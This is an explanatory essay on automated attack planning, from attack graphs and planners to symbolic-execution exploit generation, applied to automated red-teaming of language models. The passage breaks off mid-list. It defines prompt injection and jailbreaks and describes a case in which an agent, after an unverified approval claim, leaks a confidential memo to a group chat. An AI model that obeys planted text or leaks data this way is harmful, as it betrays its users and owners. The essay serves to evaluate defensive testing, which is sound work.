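# What Automated Attack Planning Research Predicts About AI Agents That Red Team AI

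## Automated adversaries and how their success is judged

An automated adversary is a program that searches for working attacks on a target without a person choosing each step. Researchers have built such programs to attack computer networks and ordinary software for more than two decades. AI developers now use them against language models and against agents, which are language models that can call tools and act on a user's behalf. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that OpenAI trained for this purpose.

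If an automated attacker spends a week on a new model and finds very little, the model may be hard to break. It may also be easy to break in some way the attacker never tried, or the attacker may have broken it without any test detecting it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for the attack tools themselves, because a report of no violations can't show on its own whether the target resisted the attacks or the tool missed a flaw. Such a report is evidence of the model's robustness only to the extent that the attacker would have found a flaw if there had been one.

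### Red teaming and its vocabulary

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its flaws before others do. The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side, according to a 2023 account by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Computer security adopted the term and kept its adversarial meaning. The glossary entry *red team* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate a likely adversary's attacks on an organisation so that the defenders learn what works.

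In AI, "red teaming" has a looser meaning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour. Much of this testing has consisted of typing prompts. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to try to make eight language models do things like get a sum wrong or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET reported that some experts thought this was closer to stress-testing software than to traditional red teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, treats AI red teaming as a specialised descendant of cyber red teaming. AI developers can learn from the cyber record only if this view is at least partly right, because software and models differ as targets.

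A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a system do something it should not. For example, a web shop might accept orders for negative quantities. An exploit is the input or sequence of actions that uses the flaw. In the web shop, an attacker could order -2 mugs, and the shop would then owe them money.

Work on language models has added two terms that people often confuse, as Willison (2024) complained. Prompt injection is text planted in a model's input to make it follow an attacker instead of its user or developer. For example, a recipe page might contain a hidden line telling any AI reader to finish with a pirate joke. The victim is the user who asks an assistant to summarise the recipe and gets the joke too. Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect, because the text arrives in outside material. In the direct form, the attacker types it to the model. A jailbreak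 is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker might be a player who poses as the teacher who marks a quiz, to get answers that the quiz bot must never reveal.

### An attack as a search in four parts

AI planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, offers a compact way to describe all these programs. In *Simulated Penetration Testing*, Hoffmann (2015) sets out the version that applies to networks. The planner receives a starting state and a goal, which are both sets of facts, and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the attacker can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true. In the simplest models, the attacker never loses anything it has gained, so taking an action only adds its effects to *S*, the current set of facts. The planner has a plan when *S* contains every fact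 in the goal.

The list of actions is called the action model. A planner that doesn't attack a real target needs nothing more, because it can compare its own facts with the goal. A program that attacks a real target also needs a success check, which tests whether the attack worked and is called an oracle, a grader or a judge in the literature. Zhou and colleagues similarly specify each of their 46 test scenarios with an initial state, limits on what the attacker may do, an objective and an oracle, plus a security policy that defines what counts as a violation.

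Take a small office. The program starts on the guest network, and its goal is to read the payroll folder. Its action model has three entries:

1. From the guest network, take control of the printer, which still has its factory password.
2. From the printer, obtain the login of the scanner account stored on it.
3. With that login, open the payroll folder, which somebody shared with the scanner account by mistake.

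At the start, only the printer action is available. Taking it makes the login action available, and the login opens the folder, so the program reaches its goal in three steps. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) puts language-model agents inside a similar loop. On each pass, the planner checks whether it can reach the goal. If it cannot, it lists the actions whose preconditions hold. A language model works out what each action actually changed.

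If the second action were missing because whoever wrote the list had never thought of printers storing logins, the program would take over the printer, find no further action to take, and report that no route to payroll exists. That report would be correct given the program's action model, but the office would be as open to attack as before.

Even with the missing action restored, a faulty success check can give the wrong result. If the check looks only for a working login, on the assumption that logins open folders, the program scores a success after two steps and stops. The assumption happens to hold in this office, but in the office next door, where the scanner account cannot open payroll, the same check would report a breach that never happened. If the check instead looks for a file called "payroll" and the accountant has renamed it "wages", the program opens the folder and reads everyone's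 salary but is recorded as a failure.

A language-model attacker has no such list. It can send any text, so its action model is in effect whatever attacks it generates through the channels its harness (the code that gives it tools and passes messages to the target) leaves open. Actions can still be missing, but they are harder to notice without a written list.

One of the case studies by Zhou and colleagues illustrates the four parts with an AI target. They used Promptfoo, an automated attack tool, to attack Clawith, an office platform where several AI agents work alongside people. The attacker started as an ordinary member of a group chat. One agent in the chat could contact a second agent, which the attacker could not reach directly and which held a management-only memo. The action model allowed five chat messages. The goal was to extract the memo's three figures, and the check searched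 the agents' messages, files and group replies for the actual values. The first agent turned down three requests. It then accepted an unverified claim of approval, and it fetched all three values and posted them to the group only after the fifth message, so a limit of four messages would have missed the leak.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published rates are the fraction of forbidden requests that the attacker eventually got answered, not the fraction of attempts that worked. These rates therefore depend heavily on the number of tries. In an earlier comparison on a Llama 2 model, which they revisit, one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and another 0.31, but the first had drawn 392 responses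 per request and kept the most promising one, while the second had drawn only one. If one try works with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a request that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

They also sent a smaller Llama 2 model each request 50 times without any jailbreak, with the randomness turned up. This got answers to 83 percent of the requests, compared with a reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The judges were not identical and these models are old, but repeated attempts also raise the chance of at least one success against newer models.

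*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) shows why a success rate needs a stated unit. An automated run of 674 attacks against Meta's Llama Scout model had a reported overall success rate of 85 percent. But only 401 of the attacks, about 60 percent, ended in full jailbreaks, and 253 ended in refusal. The 85 percent must be the share of something other than single attacks.

A program can often confirm a crash or a stolen file mechanically, but whether a paragraph of text amounts to harmful help is a matter of opinion, and researchers usually leave that judgment to another model. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured judges' precision (the share of flagged responses that really are successes) and recall (the share of real successes that the judge flags). A purpose-built classifier had precision of 0.835 and recall of 0.974. Three general chat models acting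 as judges had similar or better precision, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06. At those rates, if 50 of 100 responses were real successes, the classifier would report a success rate of about 58 percent, and the chat model with the lowest recall would report 3 or 4 percent.

Equal accuracy does not rescue a comparison either. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

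TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each. Because its errors fall differently on the two, one system shows a rate of 60 percent and the other 46.

An inaccurate judge is especially misleading when an attack gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred, with independent errors, a 392-try attack will appear to succeed 98 percent of the time against a model that never complied. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a milder version of this effect in real data. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which works by drawing many samples, had the highest reported success rate but ranked last after correction for the judge's precision. *Did the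 LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested fairly small models, concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

For agents that act, it is better to check what happened. In a second case study, Zhou and colleagues had Promptfoo spend ten messages trying to get a coding agent to reveal a secret key. Their check searched all ten replies for the key and didn't find it. They score this as a failure to demonstrate an attack, which is a weaker claim than saying the agent is secure. They record timeouts and delivery failures separately, because a message that never arrived doesn't test the agent.

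### How much a clean result is worth

After a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, CSET observed that red teaming can prove a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that an absence of findings does not mean the risk is low, and notes that results vary with the team's make-up, instructions, tools and number of attack rounds. Despite these limits, clean results have some value, and Kaur (2026) works out how much in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

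If a model answers each prompt on a fixed list harmfully with probability *p*, then *n* independent prompts produce no harmful answers with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 520 prompts and a true rate of one in a thousand, that happens 59 percent of the time. If a tester sees no harmful answers in 520 prompts, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about one in 174. That is useful assurance against common failures but almost none against rare, catastrophic ones, and it covers only prompts like those on the list.

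Each message from an adaptive attacker depends on the last reply, so a campaign of a hundred messages is one trial rather than a hundred. The relevant rates are how often a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, *q*₁, and against an acceptable one, *q*₀. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the target is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). In Kaur's illustrative figures, a failed campaign with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 cuts those odds to a ninth of their previous value. One with rates of 0.9 and 0.85 looks just as strong in a table of success rates, but its failure cuts the odds only to two thirds.

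To estimate *q*₁, researchers need to test the attacker on a positive control, a model known to have the flaw, and measure how often the attacker finds it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish this rate. Without it, nobody can say how much reassurance to take from an AI attacker's report that it found nothing.

### Three kinds of novelty

People often want to know whether an automated adversary found anything new, and the answer depends on which of three things "new" means.

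A new attack can mean a new instance of a known attack, as when the factory-password trick works on a second printer or a familiar coding mistake turns up in a different program. Skilled human attackers rely on such variants. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero research team, found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to those who maintain the software) detected in real attacks in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* put the full-year count at 17 of 41. Schneier (2021), in *On Vulnerability-Adjacent Vulnerabilities*, quotes earlier remarks in which Stone blamed incomplete patches, saying attackers had no need to invent new classes of bug when the old ones kept working.

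A new combination chains known attacks in an order nobody had noticed, as the route to the payroll folder does. In the commercial planning model that Hoffmann describes, every action exploits a known vulnerability, so the planner can surprise a network's owner only with a new combination of known exploits.

A new class of attack is an action that no one had listed. For example, someone might work out the salaries by timing the file server's responses before anyone has thought of timing as a leak. A planner with a fixed action model cannot find such an attack, however long it runs. A language model might, because it isn't confined to a list, but this has to be shown case by case. *GPT-Red* acknowledges that humans may find classes of attack that its attacker does not consider. Experts also have to settle by argument how different an attack must be to count as a new class.

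### Five questions for any case

Whether the target is a network, a program or a model, five questions bring out how much a case of automated attack proves.

1. What did the program search? A map of a network, the inputs to a program and the space of possible chat messages are very different things to cover.
2. What did people supply? In the office example they supplied the map, all three actions and the goal, which left the program only the ordering.
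3. What decided success? A stolen value matched character by character deserves more trust than a chat model's verdict.
4. What did it find that people had missed? Here the three kinds of novelty matter, and so does how hard people had already looked.
5. Where did it break? An attacker's known failures mark out the flaws that its silence says least about.

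## Attack graphs and planners for known networks, 2002–2015

In a penetration test, specialists attack a network with its owner's permission and report to the owner how they got in. They have to work out a route through the network and then follow it. Early research on automating these tests dealt mostly with working out the route, and its programs started with a full description of the network, which real intruders lack.

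The basic product of this research was the attack graph, a diagram of the ways an attacker can chain single exploits to reach a goal. Phillips and Swiler introduced the idea in 1998 in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, but red teams still drew such graphs by hand for some years.

Take a veterinary clinic with three machines: a web server for bookings, the receptionist's desktop and a records server. An attacker on the internet wants control of the records server. The firewall admits outside traffic only to the web server, and the records server accepts database connections only from the web server and logins only from the desktop. The attacker has four moves:

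1. Web exploit: from the internet, take over the web server through a flaw in its booking software.
2. Desktop exploit: from the web server, take over the desktop through a flaw in its file sharing.
3. Database exploit: from the web server, take over the records server through a flaw in its database program.
4. Trusted login: from the desktop, log in to the records server, which asks the receptionist for no password.

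### Drawing every route

Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002), in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, generated the graphs automatically with a model checker, a tool engineers use to find bugs in circuits and protocols. The checker takes a description of a system as states and transitions, plus a property that should hold in every state, and searches for a violation. For the clinic, each state records which machines the attacker controls, and each transition is one of the four moves. The property is that the attacker never controls the records server.

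Three machines give eight combinations, of which the attacker can reach five: no machines, the web server alone, the web server and the desktop, the web server and the records server, and all three. The property fails in the two that include the records server. An ordinary model checker would report one violation, perhaps the web exploit followed by the database exploit, and stop. Sheyner and colleagues modified theirs to keep every reachable state from which a violation can still follow, with all the transitions between those states. For the clinic, that gives three attacks:

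- web exploit, database exploit
- web exploit, desktop exploit, trusted login
- web exploit, desktop exploit, database exploit

Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint the paper, with its proofs and timings, in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. The graph is a tuple (*S*, τ, *S*₀, *S*ₛ) of states, transitions, starting states and success states. The team proved that the graph is exhaustive, meaning it contains every attack the model allows, and succinct, meaning every state in it belongs to some attack.

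An exhaustive graph lets the owner test a repair before making it. If the clinic fixes only the database flaw, the route through the desktop remains, so the clinic must also fix the desktop or end the trusted login. Fixing the web server alone would stop all three attacks. The team proved that finding the smallest set of repairs that stops every attack is NP-complete, so no fast method for large graphs is known.

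They also added probabilities to the graph. In their example, which used detection rates they chose arbitrarily, an intruder had a 0.2 probability of taking the target undetected. Monitoring the traffic between the two inner machines cut this to 0.025, while monitoring the target itself cut it only to 0.16.

The difficulty was that the graphs grew quickly as the examples became more complex. The first example had two target machines, a firewall, an alarm system and four exploits. It had 101 reachable states, and the tool took about five seconds. The team then added two machines, four exploits, some vulnerabilities and a more flexible firewall, which raised the number of reachable states to 6,190. The finished graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build.

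Model checking accounted for only five minutes of that, and the team expected to speed up the rest. But faster code can't do much about the number of states, which can double with each extra machine. With thirty machines, each either controlled by the attacker or not, there are more than a billion possible states.

### The assumption that attackers never lose ground

According to Hoffmann's survey of the field, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik simplified the problem in 2002 by assuming that attacks are monotonic, meaning that an attacker never loses a privilege already gained. Since no move can then prevent another, the order of moves doesn't matter, and the program can keep a single growing list of what the attacker has.

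In the clinic, the list starts with the attacker's own machine. The first round adds the web server, and the second adds both the desktop and the records server. A third round adds nothing, so the program stops. If there are *n* things to gain, the list is complete after at most *n* rounds, however many combinations those *n* things could form. An attack can therefore be found in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Hoffmann notes that finding the one that takes the least effort is still NP-complete in general.

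The monotonicity assumption leaves out some cases, such as exploits that crash their target when they fail. If the database exploit crashed the clinic's records server, the attacker would lose the trusted login too, and a monotonic model cannot represent that. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* criticizes model checkers for not scaling and monotonic methods for being unable to represent real situations.

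Hoffmann is more forgiving of the assumption that attackers never lose what they gain, arguing that they seldom lose access or passwords unless somebody notices the intrusion. A cautious network owner can also tolerate the error, because ignoring losses makes the attacker look stronger. The program may report a route that would fail in practice, but it won't miss one that the full model allows.

MulVAL, which Ou and colleagues developed in 2005 and 2006, builds monotonic attack graphs with logical rules. In words, two of the rules it needs for the clinic are:

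- An attacker can run code on a machine if the machine runs a program with a remotely exploitable flaw and the attacker can connect to that program.
- An attacker can connect to a program if the attacker can run code on some machine from which the firewall allows the connection.

The user supplies facts about machines, flaws and firewall settings, and a logic engine works backwards from the goal. To show that the attacker can run code on the records server, it looks for a flaw there (in the database program) and a machine with access to it (the web server). It then works out how the attacker could run code on the web server, and continues this way until it reaches the internet.

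Each node in this graph is a single fact or rule application, not a state of the whole network. A hundred machines have about 10,000 ordered pairs that might be connected, which a computer can handle easily, but about 10³⁰ combinations of controlled and uncontrolled machines.

### From a plan to a real break-in

An attack graph shows that a route exists in the model, but someone has to try the route to find out whether it exists in the network. The company Core Security was well placed to do this because it sold Core Impact, a penetration-testing tool with a library of working exploits. Its researchers connected the tool to an AI planner in work they presented from 2010 and posted online in 2013 as *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013).

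They wrote each exploit as an action in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format that many planners can read. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, the clinic's database exploit would look like this:

```
(:action database_exploit
  :parameters (?s - host ?t - host)
  :precondition (and
    (compromised ?s)
    (has_OS ?t Windows)
    (has_service ?t clinic_database)
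    (TCP_connectivity ?s ?t database_port))
  :effect (and
    (installed_agent ?t high_privileges)
    (increase (time) 40)))
```

Here `?s` is the machine the attacker works from and `?t` is the target. The attacker must already control `?s`, and `?t` must run the right operating system and service and accept a connection from `?s`. If these conditions hold, the exploit installs an agent, a small program through which the attacker commands `?t`, and the clock advances by 40 seconds.

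The tool and the planner work in a loop. A translation program turns the exploits in the tool's library into PDDL actions and turns what the tool has recorded about the network into the starting state. The user picks a target, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the target in the least total time. The tool then launches those exploits against the real machines.

Suppose the web and desktop exploits take ten seconds each and the trusted login takes five. The planner would go through the desktop, which takes 25 seconds, because the route through the database has fewer steps but takes 50.

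Success is easy to check here, because an agent either reports back from the captured machine or doesn't. Even well-tested exploits sometimes fail, so a plan that is correct in the model can still stop partway through.

Planners explore only promising parts of the attack graph rather than building all of it, which let them scale much further than earlier methods. Most of those methods had produced graphs only for networks of fewer than 20 machines, according to a 2005 survey that Lucangeli Obes and colleagues quote. In March 2010, the Core team's library held about 700 exploits, of which nearly 300 worked remotely. Each exploit needed a separate action for every operating system it could attack, for a total of about 1,800 actions.

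The better of two planners, given 1,600 possible actions, found an attack in a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds, using less than 4 GB of memory. Attacks that passed through up to twenty machines in a row, with plans of more than sixty steps, needed no extra memory. Doubling the possible actions from 720 to 1,440 increased the running time by 124 percent for one planner and 163 percent for the other. Planning the capture of 100 machines in a network of 200 took under six seconds.

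The team pointed out that a planner, unlike most attack-graph tools, can handle exploits that make the attacker lose something. But Hoffmann, who wrote one of the two planners and advised Core, observed that no action in their model does this. Each action also starts from one captured machine and captures one more. With a single target, finding the fastest attack is therefore equivalent to finding the shortest route on a road map, which a textbook algorithm solves.

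Core still used a general planner because it was cheaper than writing a new program, could handle several targets, and could offer the user alternative plans. The company has sold the system since 2010, mostly as a way to show security staff where to look. In a 2015 talk, Hoffmann said he had heard that customers liked it so much that Core was reluctant to pay for improvements.

### When the attacker has to guess

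All of this assumes the planner has correct information about every machine. Owners usually know which machines they have and how these connect, but they can't keep track of every program that every employee has updated. Core's tool dealt with this by scanning the network heavily beforehand and planning for the most plausible configuration. But scans take time, create traffic, and still leave some doubt about the configuration.

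The simplest remedy is to give each exploit a probability of success. Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes (2013), in *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios*, start with an attacker who has several exploits for one machine and wants to get in as fast as possible. If exploit *k* takes time *t*ₖ and works with probability *p*ₖ, independently of the others, the attacker should try them in increasing order of *t*ₖ/*p*ₖ. With two exploits, trying the first one first is better exactly when

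*t*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*t*₂ < *t*₂ + (1 − *p*₂)*t*₁,

which simplifies to *t*₁/*p*₁ < *t*₂/*p*₂.

Suppose the clinic's database exploit takes 40 seconds and works 80 percent of the time, while a second exploit for the same server takes 10 seconds and works 10 percent of the time. Dividing time by probability of success gives 50 for the first and 100 for the second, so the slower exploit should go first. The expected time is then 42 seconds, against 46 in the other order. Penetration-testing tools at the time did not make this calculation. The open-source tool Metasploit could launch every applicable exploit, but in arbitrary order.

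Building larger plans out of this rule let the team handle networks of up to 1,000 machines. They could estimate the exploits' running times because Core ran all its exploits every night against more than 748 virtual machines in its laboratory.

The weak point is the assumption that exploit attempts succeed or fail independently. Two exploits often fail for the same reason, and an exploit that fails against a patched server will fail again the next time. If a planner gives every attempt an independent 30 percent chance of success, it can break into any server in its model by retrying often enough. Hoffmann therefore recommends letting a planner use each exploit only once per target. The repeated jailbreak attempts discussed earlier are different, because a language model that samples its replies at random can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

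A more faithful model puts the uncertainty in the attacker's knowledge. The server either has the flaw or doesn't, and the attacker does not know which. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a tuple

⟨*S*, *A*, *O*, *T*, *O*, *r*, *b*₀⟩.

The parts are, in order:

- the set of possible states, here the configurations of the machines and which of them the attacker controls
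- the set of actions, here scans, exploits and giving up
- the set of observations, such as "port open"
- the transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into *s*′
- the observation function *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*), the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to *s*′ (by custom it shares its letter with the set of observations)
- the reward *r*, positive for capturing a machine and negative for the time and risk of each action
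- the initial belief *b*₀, a probability for each state before the attack begins

After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the attacker replaces the old belief *b* with

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*).

A scan doesn't change the target, so for scans the formula just removes the states that don't fit the observation and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the clinic may have moved its database elsewhere or patched it since the last test. The attacker, who has already captured the web server, believes that the records server has no database with probability 0.5, a patched one with probability 0.3 and a flawed one with probability 0.2. A scan then shows that the database port is open, which rules out the first case. The remaining two had a combined probability of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the new probabilities are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6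 for a patched database and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a flawed one.

An attack may be worth making only if the attacker scans first. Suppose the records server is worth 150 points, launching the database exploit deducts 40 and scanning deducts 2. Launching the exploit without scanning yields an average of 0.2 × 150 − 40 = −10 points. Scanning first, and launching the exploit only if the port is open, yields an average of 0.5 × (0.4 × 150 − 40) − 2 = 8 points.

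A POMDP solver makes such trade-offs throughout the attack. In a small test by Sarraute and colleagues, the target probably ran Windows, and two of the four available exploits used the same port. The best plan was to scan that port first and, if it was open, try the Windows exploit without confirming the operating system, because the benefit of confirming it didn't justify the extra step.

The solver can also learn from failure. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) gives an example in which two exploits both require a certain memory protection to be off. The second exploit initially has about a 20 percent chance of working, but only about 5 percent once the first has failed. If success earns 100 points and each attempt deducts 10, the second exploit's expected return drops from 10 to −5, so the attacker should give up on that machine.

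This accuracy requires a very large number of states, on the order of *C*^*M* if each of *M* machines can be in any of *C* configurations. In experiments by Sarraute and colleagues, eight machines with one exploit each gave 6,562 states and a 71 MB input file, and the solver ran out of memory while reading it.

*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* avoids the problem by solving a POMDP for only one machine at a time. The method first splits the network at each subnetwork that an attacker must pass through to go further. Within each piece it compares individual paths, and within each subnetwork it chooses which machine to attack first. It then solves a small POMDP for each machine and passes the values back towards the attacker's starting point. The clinic's web server holds nothing worth stealing, but its value includes what the attacker can expect to gain from the machines behind it.

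With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the method always finished in under 37 seconds. On networks small enough to solve exactly, its plans were 1.96 percent worse than the exact solution on average and 14.1 percent worse at most. The average loss grew with the number of machines, reaching 4.37 percent at six. Nobody could measure the loss at 100 machines because the exact method doesn't run at that size. The approximations never overstate the attacker's expected return but can understate it, and defenders would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one.

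### Hoffmann's taxonomy

In 2015, Hoffmann classified these models along two dimensions. The first is how a model handles the attacker's uncertainty. It can ignore the uncertainty, treat the outcomes of actions as chance events, or treat the state of the network as hidden. The second is how freely actions can interact. In the most restricted models, every action is a hop from one machine to the next. Monotonic models allow actions with several preconditions, but the attacker never loses anything already gained. General models don't restrict how actions interact.

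| Uncertainty | Hops between machines | Monotonic actions | General actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest path (Core's planner) | Planning without losses (most attack graphs) | Classical planning |
| In action outcomes | Canadian Hacker Problem | Attack-asset MDP | Factored MDP |
| In states | Partially observable Canadian Hacker Problem | Attack-asset POMDP | Factored POMDP (includes the POMDP models above) |

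An MDP is a POMDP without the hidden state, and "factored" means that a list of variables describes each state. Hoffmann named the Canadian Hacker Problem after a puzzle about a driver who learns which roads are blocked only while driving. The hacker must try an exploit to learn whether it is blocked, but never has to backtrack, because captured machines stay captured. Several of the cells were new problems with hardly any published work. Hoffmann thought the monotonic ones especially promising, since they are more realistic than Core's commercial model and much easier to solve than a general POMDP.

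His long-term goal was a program that attacks a network as a human hacker would. He called the idea "Turing Test++" because passing for a human in conversation, as the ordinary Turing test requires, would be only one part of it. Real intruders write convincing emails to employees and guess passwords from what they know about people. He thought that realistically simulating even purely technical attacks would need common-sense knowledge that no planner of the time had.

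The field had no good way to estimate an attacker's initial belief about a network. Two attackers may know very different things about the same network, and in 2015 Hoffmann considered the problem wide open. He suggested giving simulated attackers different budgets and computing each one's best chance of success, which he thought would be more informative for security teams than an average cost. He also wanted programs to return a varied set of attacks instead of a single best one. He left the defender out of his models, partly for simplicity and partly because an intrusion is more or less over once somebody notices it.

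### How the models fared against human attackers

The exhaustive methods cannot miss an attack route that exists in their model of a network. But the model is only a rough description of the network, so Hoffmann warns against treating a failure to find a route as proof of safety. Sommestad and Sandström measured how much this imprecision matters.

*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with what two teams of Swedish defence specialists achieved in a 48-hour exercise in November 2012. The targets were 199 virtual machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations, whose scripted employees clicked on every link and opened every attachment. The attackers used only public tools and publicly known exploits, all of which MulVAL's users could have listed. MulVAL produced 495,360 attack paths from the network's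 settings and the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner.

| MulVAL's prediction for full control | Captured | Not captured |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers captured a larger share of the machines that MulVAL had marked as impossible to take over (29 percent) than of those it had marked as possible (8 percent).

The 74 machines that survived despite a "possible" verdict are weak evidence against the program, since two teams with two days may not have had time to attack them. The 34 machines captured despite an "impossible" verdict are stronger evidence. In every case, the attackers had used a vulnerability that the scanner had missed. One old Windows flaw accounted for 24 of the 40 captured machines.

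Even after Sommestad and Sandström added the missing vulnerabilities by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted full control of only seven of the 34. Under one of its rules, a remote exploit gives the attacker only an ordinary user's access, but these exploits gave complete control. When the researchers also overrode that rule, MulVAL predicted all 40 captures. They also tried counting any level of access as a success, which covered all 40 but marked the vast majority of the uncaptured machines as vulnerable.

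As in the office example, the search was sound, but some facts were missing and a rule was wrong. The test covered only one tool and one scanner, on networks more vulnerable than a typical company's. But Sommestad and Sandström argue that rival tools share the same weaknesses, and the makers of attack-graph tools had recommended scanners as the source of data.

Running exploits on live machines removes some of these errors, since a wrong prediction shows up as a failed exploit, but it doesn't make a clean report reliable. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson spent 1,700 hours in a test range testing four programs that act out whole intrusions. On average, Lore compromised 97 percent of the machines, Caldera compromised 7 percent, and Infection Monkey compromised none. An owner who ran only Infection Monkey would have received a clean report even though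 Lore could compromise nearly all the machines.

Planners can find new combinations of known exploits, which is valuable in a large network because no administrator can check thousands of routes by eye. But the Core team's published scaling tests measured time and memory, so they don't show how often a planner found a route that a skilled human tester would have missed. Sheyner and colleagues hoped that model checking might find unexpected attacks, as it had found unknown bugs in hardware, but those attacks could also only be new combinations of known exploits.

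People had to write every exploit in these combinations. *Automated Attack Planning* (Sarraute, 2013) explains that the writer has to find a way to reach the flaw, trigger it so that the attacker gains control of the program, and supply code for the program to run. That code works only on a particular system and may have to be sent as plain text, with whole classes of characters forbidden. Core's planner took these exploits from the library as ready-made actions. Programs that write exploits themselves came from separate research on software analysis.

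## Automatic exploit generation: AEG and Mayhem, 2011–2012

In *AEG* (2011), Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented a program, also called AEG, that writes exploits automatically. It takes another program's source code, searches for a bug, and tries to build an input that uses the bug to open a shell, a command prompt from which an attacker can run other programs.

Earlier work had automated parts of this process. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) presented a method that generated exploits for five Microsoft programs but needed the vendor's patch to locate the bug. Sean Heelan's 2009 master's thesis at Oxford started from an input that already crashed the program. AEG was the first system to automate the whole process, from finding the bug to opening a shell.

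### Running a program on unknowns

AEG finds bugs by symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of specific values to work out which inputs lead to each path through the code. The technique dates from the 1970s but became practical for real software only in the 2000s, as constraint solvers (programs that look for values satisfying a set of conditions) improved.

Take an imaginary ticket machine that runs this program:

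```
read c, n and the numbers x1 ... xn
if c is even:
    print "closed" and stop
if c > 10:
    copy x1 + 1, ..., xn + 1 into cells 1 ... n
run the routine whose number is in cell 5
```

The programmer meant cells 1 to 4 to hold the numbers but forgot to check that *n* is at most 4. Cell 5 normally contains 20, the number of the routine that prints a ticket. Routine 90 opens the cash drawer.

An ordinary test runs the program on specific values, such as *c* = 4, and follows one path. A symbolic executor leaves *c*, *n* and the *x*s unknown. Wherever an "if" could go either way, it follows both branches and records the condition for each. Here it finds three paths: *c* is even, *c* is odd and at most 10, or *c* is odd and above 10. On the third path the program writes to memory, so the executor uses a solver to check whether any input could make it write past cell 4. Any input with *n* >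 4 on this path does, so the program has a bug.

### The exploit formula

A bug is not yet an exploit. AEG defines an exploit as an input ε that satisfies

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true.

Π_bug is the condition for reaching the bug: the input must take the program down a path that breaks a safety rule, such as the rule against writing outside the intended space. Π_exploit is the condition for taking control. The symbol ∧ means "and". If the attacker wants the cash drawer, the two conditions for the ticket machine are:

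- Π_bug: *c* is odd, *c* > 10 and *n* > 4
- Π_exploit: *x*₅ + 1 = 90

To produce an input that opens the drawer, the solver sets *x*₅ to 89, the only value allowed, and picks any values that fit the other conditions, such as *c* = 11, *n* = 5 and zeros for *x*₁ to *x*₄.

Now suppose the machine rejects any number above 50. Π_bug then includes *x*₅ ≤ 50, which contradicts *x*₅ = 89, so the formula has no solution. AEG would classify the bug as not exploitable, although an attacker could still use it to crash the machine by sending it to a routine that doesn't exist. If routine 40 printed free tickets, the classification would be wrong, because Π_exploit doesn't include that outcome.

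Real programs have something like cell 5. When a program calls a subroutine, it stores a return address, the place in the code where it should resume afterwards, near the subroutine's data. An overlong input can overwrite that address, and the program then resumes wherever the new address points. Security researchers call this a control-flow hijack. AEG's Π_exploit requires the return address to lead to attack code and that code to be intact in memory.

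Whether that is possible depends on details that the source code doesn't contain. Copying 12 bytes into a 10-byte space is a mistake in the source, but compilers often round both spaces up to 16 bytes, which makes the mistake harmless. AEG therefore works on both the source code and the compiled program:

1. It searches the source code symbolically until a path breaks a safety rule.
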